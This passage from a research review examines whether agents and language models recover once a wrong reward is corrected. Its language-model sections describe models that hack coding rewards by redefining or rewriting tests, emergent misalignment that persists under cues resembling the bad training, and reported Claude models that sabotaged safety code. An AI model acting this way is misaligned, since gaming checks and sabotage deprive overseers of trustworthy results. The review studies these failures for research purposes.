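| Driving on a highway | A penalty for changing lanes | 2 | 0.5, 1 | 123 |
| Managing a shop's stock | The cost of deliveries | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.01 | 4 |

In the grid, the wrong reward gave +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step forward, with no penalty for turning. An agent could therefore get the most reward by turning on the spot forever. With a correction penalty of λ = 0.1, the corrected agent learned to walk to the goal about as well as the agent trained on the true reward. A stronger penalty of λ = 0.2 slowed the correction, probably because it also penalized good actions.

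The highway comparison used the number of lane changes because total scores hardly differed between agents trained on the true and wrong rewards. The corrected agent changed lanes about as rarely as the true-reward agent, but it might still have driven worse in other respects.

These results show that an agent can recover from a wrong reward, at least in small environments. They are weaker evidence of whether a wrong reward does lasting damage. The agent trained on the uncorrected reward for only the first 2 or 3 per cent of its steps, before feedback could begin to change that reward. The paper does not give the training length of the true-reward agent, so that agent could correspond to either the from-scratch or the never-misspecified run. There was also no separate test on unseen levels, where poor features would be most likely to show.

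### Telling a bad reward from a damaged policy

Where a corrected agent fell short, as with λ = 0.01, the cause could be the reward rather than the agent. A weak penalty may leave the old behaviour optimal. The corrected reward would then still be misspecified, and even an agent undamaged by earlier training would learn the wrong behaviour.

A fresh policy trained on the repaired reward can separate these causes. Let A_r be the final score of the corrected run on the repaired reward, and B_r the score of a fresh run that trains on the same repaired reward for the same number of steps. B is still the score of a from-scratch run on the true reward, and the true reward determines all three scores. Then

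A_r − B = (A_r − B_r) + (B_r − B).

The difference B_r − B is the effect of the imperfect repair, and A_r − B_r is the effect of the policy's earlier training. Suppose A_r is 0.66, B_r is 0.70 and B is 0.78. The corrected run then falls 0.12 short of B, with 0.08 due to the imperfect repair and 0.04 to the earlier training.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, trained such fresh policies. Their method keeps the designer's proxy reward and adds a learned correction to it. A simulated user compares episodes from the policy trained on the current reward with episodes from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. The method fits the correction to the user's preferences but discourages changes to the reward where the proxy already ranks two episodes correctly. Where the proxy ranks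 them wrongly, the method favors lowering the reward of the worse episode.

They retrained policies on the final repaired reward in three simulations:

- In traffic control, the proxy rewarded high average speed, and the original policy had self-driving cars block a ramp so that no one could join the highway.
- In pandemic control, the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns, so the policy kept strict rules even when few people were infected.
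- In glucose monitoring, the proxy favoured cheap treatment over the health of a patient with diabetes.

New policies trained on the repaired reward with new random seeds did almost as well as possible in all three environments. This needed checking because McKinney and colleagues had found in 2023 that a reward learned from feedback can fail when a new policy trains on it. Training for longer than during the repair left performance unchanged in traffic control, improved it in pandemic control, and eventually worsened it in glucose monitoring. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore recommend training a new policy for about as many steps as each policy received during the repair, or about 1.5 million for glucose monitoring.

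In the equation above, B_r was close to B within the original training budget, so if a corrected policy had done much worse on the same repaired reward, its earlier training would have been the likely cause. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had no corrected policy to compare, because whenever the reward changed, they discarded the current policy and restarted from the reference policy's weights.

They made an exception for a fourth environment, a gridworld where the agent waters tomatoes, and started from random weights because policies that started from the reference weights never learned to exploit the proxy. An experimenter should therefore check that the corrected run learned the wrong behaviour before the switch. Otherwise, a full recovery would be little evidence that the wrong reward does no lasting damage.

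The glucose result also complicates the outcome table's advice to extend a run until it levels off, because longer training on an imperfect reward can lower the true score. The corrected and from-scratch runs therefore both need the extension. If the experimenter extends only the corrected run, its decline may look like damage, although a fresh policy would have declined in the same way.

However, a fresh policy is an imperfect control, because the feedback covers the behaviour of the policies that the user saw, and a new policy may exploit the repaired reward in a different way. B_r would then be low, and A_r − B_r could look favourable even if the corrected policy were damaged. In a simulation, the experimenter can avoid this problem by also switching a copy of the misspecified policy to the true reward.

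### From running forward to running backward

A sudden switch between two exactly known rewards makes the policy's history easier to study. *Reward Inflation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes such a switch in its study of a new training technique. The agents controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and earned reward for running forward during the first million steps and for running backward after that.

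Reward inflation multiplies each new reward by a slowly growing factor. At a rate of 2 per cent per 100,000 steps, the factor reaches 1.02^10, or about 1.22, after a million steps. Lee and colleagues compared eight agents trained with inflation and eight trained without it. The inflated agents recovered faster over the first 200,000 steps after the switch and had a larger area under the learning curve over the whole second phase (p = 0.044). Later in training, the two groups had similar scores.

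The groups seem to differ in learning speed but not in final performance, which the area alone could not have shown. With eight runs per group and no equivalence margin, a small final gap remains possible.

Both groups went through the switch, so the experiment compares two ways of recovering from it. No agent trained only on running backward, so the experiment can't show whether a million steps of running forward helped or harmed. The forward training may well have helped, because both tasks use the same information about the agent's joints and balance. The switch resembles the permuted labels in Achille and colleagues' experiments, which did no lasting damage to image classifiers.

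Inflation may also speed up learning without a switch. On ordinary HalfCheetah, it raised the average score late in training from 15,241 to 15,607. Two more groups trained to run backward from the start, one with inflation and one without, would show whether inflation specifically helps agents recover. If it does, it should help agents more after a switch than it helps these fresh agents.

Lee and colleagues suggest that inflation might keep more neurons active, but they say the experiment does not establish this as the cause. In their ordinary HalfCheetah runs, 2 per cent inflation lowered the final share of dormant neurons only from 40.1 to 38.1 per cent. Inflation might instead help the agents overcome outdated data. They learn from a replay buffer, which holds up to a million past steps and their rewards. If the buffer kept its contents at the switch, then 200,000 steps later, 80 per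 cent of the stored rewards would still be for running forward. Inflation gives newer rewards more weight, which would reduce the influence of the old ones even if the agent's network were no more flexible.

An experimenter who corrects a reward can keep the agent from training on the old, wrong rewards by recalculating every stored reward with the correct formula or by emptying the replay buffer. Recalculation is usually better because it preserves what the agent has learned about how the environment works.

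### An experiment that lacks only the switch

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) try to prevent an agent from learning to exploit a wrong reward by checking surprising experiences before it learns from them. Their method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. If the copy trained with the experience does worse according to the agent's existing value estimates, the method discards the experience.

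The experiments used four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten seeds each. In one robot task, a mechanical arm could earn an unintended bonus of 50 by staying in a small region for 15 consecutive frames. The ordinary agents learned to exploit the wrong rewards, while the filtered agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

This is evidence about prevention rather than recovery, but the experiment already has most of what a correction study needs. The wrong-reward and true-reward agents start from the same pretrained weights and stored data. An experimenter could take the wrong-reward agents half-way through training, remove the unintended bonus and continue training. The true-reward agents would serve as the never-misspecified run. Their half-way checkpoints would serve as the from-scratch run, provided no training setting depends on the planned length of training.

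In three of the gridworlds, the filtered agents reached good performance sooner than those trained on the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that rejecting disruptive experiences early made the task easier to learn. Training on the true reward is therefore not always the fastest way to learn, though it is still a fair reference point for a correction.

| Study | Corrected run | From-scratch run | Never-misspecified run |
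|---|---|---|---|
| Gajcin and colleagues | Yes, with a learned repair | Unclear | Unclear; one true-reward agent of unstated length |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | No; each new reward gets a restarted policy | Yes, on both the repaired and the true reward | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes, from forward to backward running | No | No |
| Opryshko and colleagues | No | Possibly, from a checkpoint | Yes |

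### Agents that overlearn their first experiences

Further evidence on lasting damage comes from agents that had the correct reward throughout but learned too much from their earliest data. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) call this the primacy bias in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) to train agents to make a simulated four-legged robot run. In SAC, the policy, called the actor, learns to choose actions for which the critic's estimates are high.

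A normal SAC agent updates its networks once per step. In the main test, the agent took 100 steps, updated its networks 100,000 times on that data alone, and then trained normally. It still had not recovered after almost a million further steps. The control skipped the 100,000 extra updates. The control serves as both the from-scratch and the never-misspecified run, because the two would differ by only 100 steps of experience.

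The result resembles Pawlak's finding that training first on 1,000 clean images can do more harm than training first on many corrupted ones. But an agent, unlike a classifier, collects its own training data, so this one might have failed only because the data it collected was poor.

Nikishin and colleagues tested this explanation with another group of agents, which made nine updates per step and performed poorly. They gave the data from a failed agent to a fresh agent with the same settings. Over ten runs, the fresh agents improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The failed agents had therefore collected useful data but could not learn from it.

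This is strong evidence that the problem was in the networks, although the fresh agents also later collected their own data. The result may not hold for every wrong reward. The failed agents were at least trying to run, so their data probably included some useful attempts. An agent rewarded for falling into pits might collect almost no data on the rest of the map, leaving a fresh agent little to learn from.

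### Resetting the networks but keeping the data

Based on this test, Nikishin and colleagues propose giving some or all of a network's layers new random weights at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Performance drops after each reset, then usually recovers within a few thousand steps. Unlike a student in Iterated Relearning, which learns from its predecessor, the reset network learns from the stored data.

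| Agent and tasks | Layers reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | All | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through a camera | Last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |

The scores are interquartile means over 20 seeds per game for SPR and 10 per task for the others. Emptying the replay buffer at each reset greatly hurt performance, so the method depends on keeping the stored data. Resetting the optimiser's running averages made almost no difference, because they adapt quickly to new gradients.

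Resets helped most when agents made many updates per step. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's performance. This fits the idea that the agents had learned too much from their early data, since more updates mean more passes over the same few experiences.

Later results suggest that resets help less when agents make fewer updates per step. Lee and colleagues reset SAC agents every 200,000 steps, as Nikishin and colleagues had done, but with only one critic update per step. The resets greatly reduced the share of dormant neurons but did not consistently improve scores. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, agents without resets scored 5,826, while agents with resets averaged 3,486 over the last 300,000 steps and 5,351 over the last 10,000. Much of the apparent harm came from averaging over periods when the agents were still recovering from a reset. An experimenter who resets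 a corrected policy should leave it enough time to recover before the final evaluation.

Resets can also help locate the damage after a reward correction. If a corrected agent improves greatly when it gets new weights but keeps its data, its old weights were probably the problem. As with distillation, the never-misspecified agent needs to be reset too, and only the amount by which the corrected agent gains more is evidence of damage.

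### When the corrected policy no longer explores

A corrected agent may have almost stopped exploring by the time its reward is changed, while a from-scratch agent starts by taking many random actions.

Suppose an agent has four possible moves, and finding the better reward requires three particular moves in a row, none of which its current policy would choose. If it picks a random move 1 per cent of the time, the chance of each required move is 0.0025, and the chance of all three is one in 64 million. The chance of all three is one in 64 for a fresh agent that moves at random.

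The effect also depends on what the old behaviour earns under the correct reward. If it earns a penalty, as in the gridworld when the pit's reward returns to −10, the agent will learn to avoid it and try something else. If it still earns a small reward, the agent may never have a reason to change.

Lee and colleagues created a trap of this second kind on an icy eight-by-eight grid, where the agent sometimes slips. A nearby goal gave a reward of 0.25 and a distant one gave 1. The agents used a table of values rather than a neural network, so they had no features that could be damaged. Even so, 6 of 32 ordinary agents ended up going mainly to the nearby goal. When the rate of random actions fell over 2 million steps instead of 1 million, none of the 32 did.

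The reward stayed the same in that test, but a corrected agent could fall into a similar trap, and would count as persistently degraded if judged only by its scores. More exploration does not always solve the problem. With reward inflation of 50 per cent per 100,000 steps, which makes agents rely heavily on recent rewards, the slower schedule reduced the share of trapped agents only from 94 to 59 per cent.

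The simplest control is to restart the schedule of random actions at the switch in all three runs. For agents that choose continuous actions, this means restoring the initial spread of the action distribution, or the initial value of the setting that rewards varied actions. If the gap closes, the corrected agent mainly lacked exploration. If the gap remains, the cause may be the agent's learned features, but it may also be that its random actions start from the states its old policy leads to, so it explores less widely than a fresh agent.

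### Old value estimates

A critic trained on the wrong reward can also mislead a corrected agent, because its estimates rest partly on its own earlier estimates. Suppose the wrong reward paid 1 per step for staying in one place. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the critic learns that staying is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Under the correct reward, staying pays nothing, but the critic's new training target is

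0 + 0.99 × its previous estimate.

After n rounds of updating, the estimate is still 100 × 0.99^n. If the correct goal is worth 10, staying looks better until the estimate falls below 10, which takes 230 rounds. Many agents hold the estimates used in their targets fixed for a while to keep learning stable. If they refresh these estimates every 1,000 steps, as Lee and colleagues' Atari agents do, the old behaviour would look better for 230,000 steps. The real delay could be longer, because this calculation assumes that the critic fits each new target perfectly and already knows the value of the goal.

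By itself, this error only delays recovery, but it could have a lasting effect if the agent stops exploring before the old estimates have faded. In practice, a critic's errors do not always fade. Nikishin and colleagues describe agents whose value estimates had grown far too large and did not return to normal after hundreds of thousands of steps. Resetting the networks solved the problem.

An experimenter can test for this effect by giving the corrected agent a new critic at the switch and keeping its policy. The policy should stay fixed until the critic has learned reasonable estimates, since an untrained critic would update it in random directions. If the agent then catches up with the control, its old value estimates probably caused the lag.

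When the actor and critic share layers, it is better for this test to reset only the critic's own later layers. In DrQ, which learns from camera images, both use the same early layers, and only the critic's errors train them. Resetting those layers would replace the features along with the value estimates, so the test could no longer show which had caused the gap.

### Training both agents on the same data

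If agents learn from a replay buffer, an experimenter can give the corrected and from-scratch runs the same data after the switch, as in the image experiments. Both agents act in the environment and add their experiences to one shared buffer, with every reward calculated by the correct formula. They then train on identical batches. If the corrected agent's performance on unseen levels still plateaus below the from-scratch agent's, a lack of useful data can't easily explain the gap.

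A from-scratch run normally has only its own experiences, and sharing data changes that. The experimenter should therefore also keep the ordinary runs, which don't share data. These measure the total effect of the wrong reward, including its effect on exploration, while the shared-data runs show how much of that effect comes from the networks. The distinction matters to a designer because an agent that lacks data may need only more exploration, while one with damaged networks may need new weights.

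This control doesn't suit algorithms such as PPO, which need fresh data from the current policy. For those, the experimenter can start some episodes of both agents from the same varied set of states. The corrected agent can then visit states it would no longer reach on its own, although the two agents' data will still differ.

Before running any of these controls, it is useful to search the corrected agent's stored data for the behaviour that the correct reward favours. Nikishin and colleagues did this with a DrQ agent that had learned nothing in a task that gives reward only for swinging up a pole and balancing it. About 2 per cent of the agent's stored episodes reached the goal, so it had received the reward but failed to learn from it.

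## Language models trained on exploitable rewards and then corrected

A language model learning to program usually earns its reward by passing automatic tests. If the model can interfere with the tests, it may learn to do that instead. This is a form of reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the intended task. Closing the loophole corrects the reward. Several research groups have trained matched models with and without such loopholes, but they have mostly tried to prevent hacking rather than test what happens when a model that already hacks keeps training after the loophole is closed.

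### A coding environment with a removable loophole

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces an open environment in which Qwen3-4B, a small language model, solves LeetCode programming exercises. A test function checks each answer. When the loophole is on, the model can replace this function by defining its own version. The prompt gives the function's name but doesn't mention that it can be replaced. The experimenters also run the original tests separately, so they always know the true reward.

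Before training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09 per cent of its answers. It found the loophole after about 80 to 100 of the 200 steps of reinforcement learning. On evaluation problems, about 79 per cent of the trained model's answers were wrong but passed the model's own tests, and another 14 per cent were correct but still replaced the test function. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole had a hacking rate of about zero.

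The model without the loophole came from a never-misspecified run, and the experimenters used it as the control for judging methods of prevention, such as penalising hacks that a monitor detects. Models trained with the best methods performed about as well as the control, without a significant increase in hacking. With a perfect monitor, these models solved more problems than the control. Similarly, Opryshko and colleagues' filtered agents sometimes learned faster than agents trained on the true reward.

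The claim of similar performance is weaker than it sounds. In the coding experiments, a method counted as successful if a paired t-test found no significant shortfall from the control, which doesn't establish equivalence. The test compared each problem's average score over three seeds, so it measured variation between problems much better than variation between training runs. But most runs either avoided hacking entirely or ended with hacking rates of 40 to 60 per cent, and an occasional failure of that size could easily not show up in three seeds.

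### The missing corrected run

To produce a corrected run, the experimenter would take the model that learned to hack, close the loophole and continue training. If this second phase also lasted 200 steps, the existing 200-step control could serve as the from-scratch run, provided the control's learning-rate schedule did not depend on its planned length. For each seed, the experimenter would only have to extend two runs by 200 steps each, one that had learned to hack and one that never could. Each original run took about three hours on four graphics processors, so the experiment would take little compute.

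The learning algorithm could make recovery slow even if the model's features were intact. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) generates several answers to each problem, 16 in this case, and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If every answer fails, the group teaches the model nothing about solving the problem. A model that solves a problem with probability p gets at least one correct answer in a group of 16 with probability

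1 − (1 − p)^16.

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 81 per cent for p = 0.1 but 15 per cent for p = 0.01. A corrected model that has stopped attempting hard problems would therefore learn from fewer of them than the control, like an agent that no longer explores.

Closing the loophole also leaves some of the old behaviour in place. A correct answer that needlessly redefines the test function receives the same reward as one that does not, so further training does little to discourage the redefinition. The experimenter would need two held-out tests, one with the loophole closed to measure programming ability and one with it open to measure the tendency to hack.

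In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models with and without permission to rewrite the tests. They then measured hacking and programming accuracy separately, the first with that permission and the second without it. A fall in hacking is not necessarily recovery, because hacking also fell temporarily in their experiments when nobody had corrected the reward. In the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but failed their own versions. They then tried to solve the problems honestly until about step 25, when they returned to hacking with a method that worked. This happened with all five seeds for both models.

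The rebound depended on how often honest attempts succeeded. On easier problems, one of the two models never returned to hacking. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, both models returned to hacking sooner. A corrected model might behave well on problems it can solve and hack on those it can't, so the test with the loophole open should include some very hard problems.

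Wu and Tang also looked for changes inside the models. They took pairs of sentences that differed in a single concept and averaged the differences in the model's internal activations to get a direction for that concept. They did this for shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. The directions in the hacking models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with those in the original models, where 1 means the same direction. The hacking models seem to have used an existing concept of shortcuts more often without changing it. This is what we would expect if the damage were shallow, but the sentences were unrelated to programming, so the test provides little evidence about the features a model needs to write good code.

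### Closing loopholes as the model finds them

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) correct the reward during training. They look for signs of hacking in answers that pass the tests, and a second language model proposes a repair to the test environment. The repair takes effect only if the hack now fails and known good solutions still pass. The original answer keeps its reward so that the model has no incentive to hide what it did.

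Researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 160 steps on 256 programming tasks, then tested it on 120 new tasks that still had loopholes. A separate check that the model could not influence determined whether it had really solved them.

| Model | Hacking rate on new tasks | Solved with one attempt | Solved with eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 9.1% | 24.2% |
| Trained with loopholes left open | 83.0% | 9.5% | 21.7% |
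| Trained with repairs, also applied to similar tasks | 0.0% | 19.7% | 46.7% |

Training with open loopholes left the model no better at solving the tasks than before. It may have learned nothing useful, or it may have learned something but preferred to hack when it could. The scores fit either explanation because the loopholes were open during the test. Testing the same models on repaired versions of the new tasks would show which is correct.

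The repaired run is closer to a never-misspecified run than to a corrected one, even though the reward for many tasks went from wrong to right. Only about 25 of the model's 40,960 answers during training were hacks (0.06 per cent), so it never had a strong hacking habit to unlearn. The model trained without repairs began hacking heavily at around step 72.

Lu and colleagues also ran an 80-step "rescue", which appears to be a corrected run, and versions repaired before the first step, which are close to never-misspecified runs. Their main comparison includes neither. Even with these runs, the experiment could not detect lasting damage from the models' earlier training on 11,000 examples, 3,000 of which showed hacking, because the controls had that training too.

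The confidence intervals in this study come from resampling the test tasks. Lu and colleagues spread 20 training runs over almost as many conditions, so most conditions must have had only one run. The difference between 21.7 and 46.7 per cent is large enough to be convincing, but the smaller differences between methods of prevention might change with another seed.

### Bad examples followed by a better reward

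*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing recovery. Its models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A program checked the answer, but the models could alter both the problem and the checker. Before reinforcement learning, the models trained on 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model, of which about 1.2 per cent (fewer than 200) contained hacks.

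Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to hack when it went straight to reinforcement learning. After training on the examples, it almost never hacked at first, but its hacking rate rose to between 80 and 90 per cent during reinforcement learning. The examples had changed how the model responded to reinforcement learning, though its initial behaviour hardly showed this.

Khalifa and colleagues then reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A correct answer still earned 1 and a failed one 0. All three penalties brought hacking below 20 per cent, and true performance recovered and kept improving throughout training. But a model trained only on the honest examples did best, solving about 78 per cent of the problems and hardly ever hacking, even without a penalty.

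This gap does not show that the bad examples did lasting damage, because the penalised models were still improving and might have closed it with more training. The two kinds of run also differed in both their examples and their rewards, so either could have contributed to the gap. Training a model on honest examples and then with the same penalty would separate the effect of the examples from that of the rewards.

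The penalised reward is also an imperfect repair. Suppose a model has probability q of solving a particular problem honestly. An honest attempt then earns q on average, while a successful hack earns 1 − p for certain. Hacking pays more whenever

q < 1 − p.

Even with the largest penalty, p = 0.75, a model that can always hack successfully should hack any problem it has less than a 25 per cent chance of solving. Some of the remaining hacking may therefore be a correct response to the new reward rather than a leftover from the bad examples.

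The penalties also reduced cheating on other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share of passing answers that cheated was 0.03 for the original model, 0.38 after training without a penalty, and 0.15 after training with the largest penalty. Khalifa and colleagues do not give the share for the model trained on honest examples, so it is unclear how much of the difference between 0.15 and 0.03 is due to the hacks.

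### Realignment with about 120 examples

Training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Reward hacking can cause it. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose when models began to hack, but not in runs in which models never learned to hack. As with Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' tomato gridworld, the experimenter therefore needs to check that the model was hacking before the reward was corrected.

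In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested how easily good training reverses emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then measured how often it expressed malicious intent or recommended illegal or unethical acts in response to 44 prompts, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world.

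Further fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. This fast recovery suggests that the damage was shallow. On a broader set of tests, however, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so training on an unrelated subject had removed most of the general misalignment but less of the original tendency to write insecure code.

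No control matched the retrained model exactly. Wang and colleagues had the original GPT-4o and versions of it fine-tuned only on correct examples, and those fine-tuned versions showed no emergent misalignment. An exact from-scratch run would train the original GPT-4o on the same 120 good examples, and a never-misspecified run would train it first on 6,000 secure programs and then on those 120 examples. Both resulting models would probably score close to zero on the 44 prompts.

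GPT-4o already behaves well before this training, so a from-scratch run would meet the threshold immediately and savings would be undefined. The final gap is the more useful comparison, though the number of good examples needed for recovery is still worth knowing.

The result is also only indirect evidence about wrong rewards. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, but they tested realignment on the GPT-4o model that had learned from examples. Another reason for caution is that, in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), almost immediate realignment depended partly on superficial properties of the training data, and models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

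Internal measurements might reveal changes that are not detected with the 44 prompts. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they called the toxic persona, responded to speech by morally questionable characters. It became more active when as little as 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a model that had been trained to hack coding tasks and scored zero on the same prompts. Measuring this feature again after realignment would help show whether the model had returned to its earlier internal state or had only changed its answers.

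### When the test resembles the bad training

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retrained misaligned models on far more good data and still found traces of the old behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. They asked the models eight general questions 100 times each, with three seeds for each amount of good data.

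After 10,000 good examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. The experimenters then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts resemble the insecure-code training. The rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, at 0.41 per cent, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o. Only two of the eight questions produced misaligned answers.

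A rate of 0.41 per cent is only about ten of the 2,400 answers, so the exact rate is uncertain. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different set of benign examples, and again with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. These results are reasonably good evidence that some misalignment remained, but the retraining removed most of it.

They also trained GPT-4o on insecure code and good conversations together instead of one after the other. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. With the coding format, the rate was 25.0 per cent. Someone who used only the standard questions would have wrongly concluded that a small amount of good data had prevented almost all the harm.

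MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported a similar problem in realistic training, where Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the Anthropic team then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to make models helpful and harmless, and found that misalignment remained in some contexts. This resembles a corrected run because the later training rewarded good behaviour, but that training didn't correct the reward on the original coding tasks.

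In these studies, the final held-out gap depends on the test used to measure it. Tests that don't resemble the bad training can miss a habit that depends on cues from it. Tests that include those cues can also mislead, because a special format may change the behaviour of any model. Dubiński and colleagues checked for this in a related experiment, where an unusual prompt produced misaligned answers from models trained on insecure code but almost none from models trained on secure code. A corrected model and its controls should answer the same questions, with and without the cues.

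### Further training without a correction

A model's behaviour may also improve after a reward correction simply because it has trained on something new. Consistency training is a kind of further training that does not use correct answers. The model learns to give similar responses to related prompts, or to agree with its own best attempts. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) applied seven such methods to models first fine-tuned to show a particular fault.

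Five of the methods train the model on answers it has generated and then selected or revised. The other two use pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give the same answer to both, and activation consistency training (ACT) trains its internal activations to match on both. The last three columns of the table give the average change in the rate of faulty behaviour, in percentage points.

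| Fault | Runs in which the five answer-based methods reduced it | ACT | BCT | Simple self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 | −0.8 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 | −0.7 |

Sycophancy here means confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. The answer-based methods increased it in most runs but had no consistent effect on a fourth fault, reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews.

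Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how stable each fault is. Their sycophantic models nearly always agreed with and praised the user, so training them to be consistent reinforced that response. Their reward-hacking models behaved much less predictably, which gave consistency training less uniform behavior to reinforce. This explanation fits the main results, but exploratory tests on models with 70 billion parameters found that consistency training increased reward hacking. Those tests used one seed per condition, so they need replication.

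Selecting the best answer sounds like an obvious cause of the changes, and its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a method generates k answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. The answer it keeps is then misaligned with probability

E[η(S_max)],

where S_max is the highest of the k scores. This maximum tends to rise with k, so selection increases misalignment if higher-scoring answers are more often misaligned and reduces it if they are less often misaligned. In most of the experiments, η hardly changed with the score. In one example, it stayed between 47 and 56 per cent across the whole range. Two of the methods also greatly reduced reward hacking with k = 1, when there was nothing to select from.

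Most of the reduction must therefore have another source, which Africa and Mani think is the shift in the data when a model trains on its own answers to new prompts. In support of this, simple self-training, which trains on one unselected answer per prompt, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points without any information about which answers were right. It did not increase sycophancy, so selection and revision probably do contribute to that effect.

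A correction experiment could include a similar control. After the misspecified phase, a copy of the model would train on its own answers for as many steps as the corrected run trains on the correct reward. If hacking fell by 30 points in the corrected run and by 7 in the copy, only about 23 points of the drop would be due to the correct reward. Without the copy, an experimenter might credit the correction with an improvement that almost any further training would have produced.

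Further training can also do harm that the chosen test doesn't measure. Africa and Mani tested their models on StrongREJECT, which scores how far a model complies with harmful requests. The average score was 0.003 before consistency training and 0.113 afterwards, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. Many of those runs had reduced the fault the training targeted.

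## Swapping the order of good and bad training

If a corrected run levels off below its controls, the wrong reward has probably done harm, but the comparison doesn't show whether the timing mattered. The wrong training came first, while the network was still forming its features. The same amount of wrong training might have done less harm later, or just as much. An order-swapped control helps tell these possibilities apart. It gets the same kinds of training as the corrected run, but with some of the correct training before the wrong reward.

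The legacy-feature hypothesis predicts that early exposure is worse, because training puts little pressure on a network that already has good features to replace them with mediocre ones. Other problems, such as a loss of exploration, could arise at any time. Whether timing matters is important to a developer whose model discovers a loophole late in training. The developer can close the loophole and carry on if only early exposure does lasting harm, but returning to a checkpoint from before the discovery is safer if late exposure is just as harmful.

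### Why the swapped run needs a final correct phase

In the simplest swap, one run trains on the wrong reward and then the correct one, and a second run trains on them in the reverse order. Both runs get the same amount of each kind of training, but they end on different rewards. In the gridworld, the second agent would finish its training by walking into the pit, because its most recent training rewarded that. Its final score would be very low even if a little more training on the correct reward could fully restore its performance.

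The swapped run therefore needs another phase of correct training at the end. The experiment then compares a bad-good run with a good-bad-good run, and both have had a chance to unlearn the wrong behaviour before the final test.

This creates a budgeting problem. Let K be the number of correct steps before the wrong phase and F the number after it. The total amount of correct training is

K + F.

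In the corrected run, K is zero. Moving the wrong phase later makes K positive, so the experimenter must either shorten F or increase the total.

### A worked example

In the running example, the corrected run trains for 40 million steps on the wrong reward, then 60 million on the correct one. Suppose the experimenter starts the wrong-reward phase 20 million steps later. The table shows the two ways of doing this, with step counts in millions and invented final scores.

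| Run | Correct steps first | Wrong steps | Correct steps last | Total correct steps | Final held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 0.72 |
| Swapped, same correct total | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0.74 |
| Swapped, same final phase | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 0.76 |

The two swapped runs are identical until step 100 million, so with a constant learning rate the experimenter can train a single run and branch off a short cooldown at each endpoint. A constant rate also prevents updates from being smaller in the late wrong phase than in the early one. This was a problem in the image experiments that used a moving window of blur.

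Comparing the corrected run with the swapped run that has the same amount of correct training tests whether early exposure to the wrong reward is worse than late exposure. The corrected run has 20 million more steps to recover. In the example it still scores lower, 0.72 against 0.74, so neither too little correct training nor too little recovery time can explain the result. If it had scored higher, its longer recovery might have been the reason.

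The swapped run with the same final phase is the right one for testing whether late exposure is worse. It has as long to recover as the corrected run and has also had 20 million more correct steps. If it still scored lower, late exposure would be the likely cause. A higher score, as in the example, could come from the extra correct steps.

Each comparison can therefore settle the question in only one direction. If the corrected run had scored 0.75, between the two swapped scores, neither comparison would have settled it.

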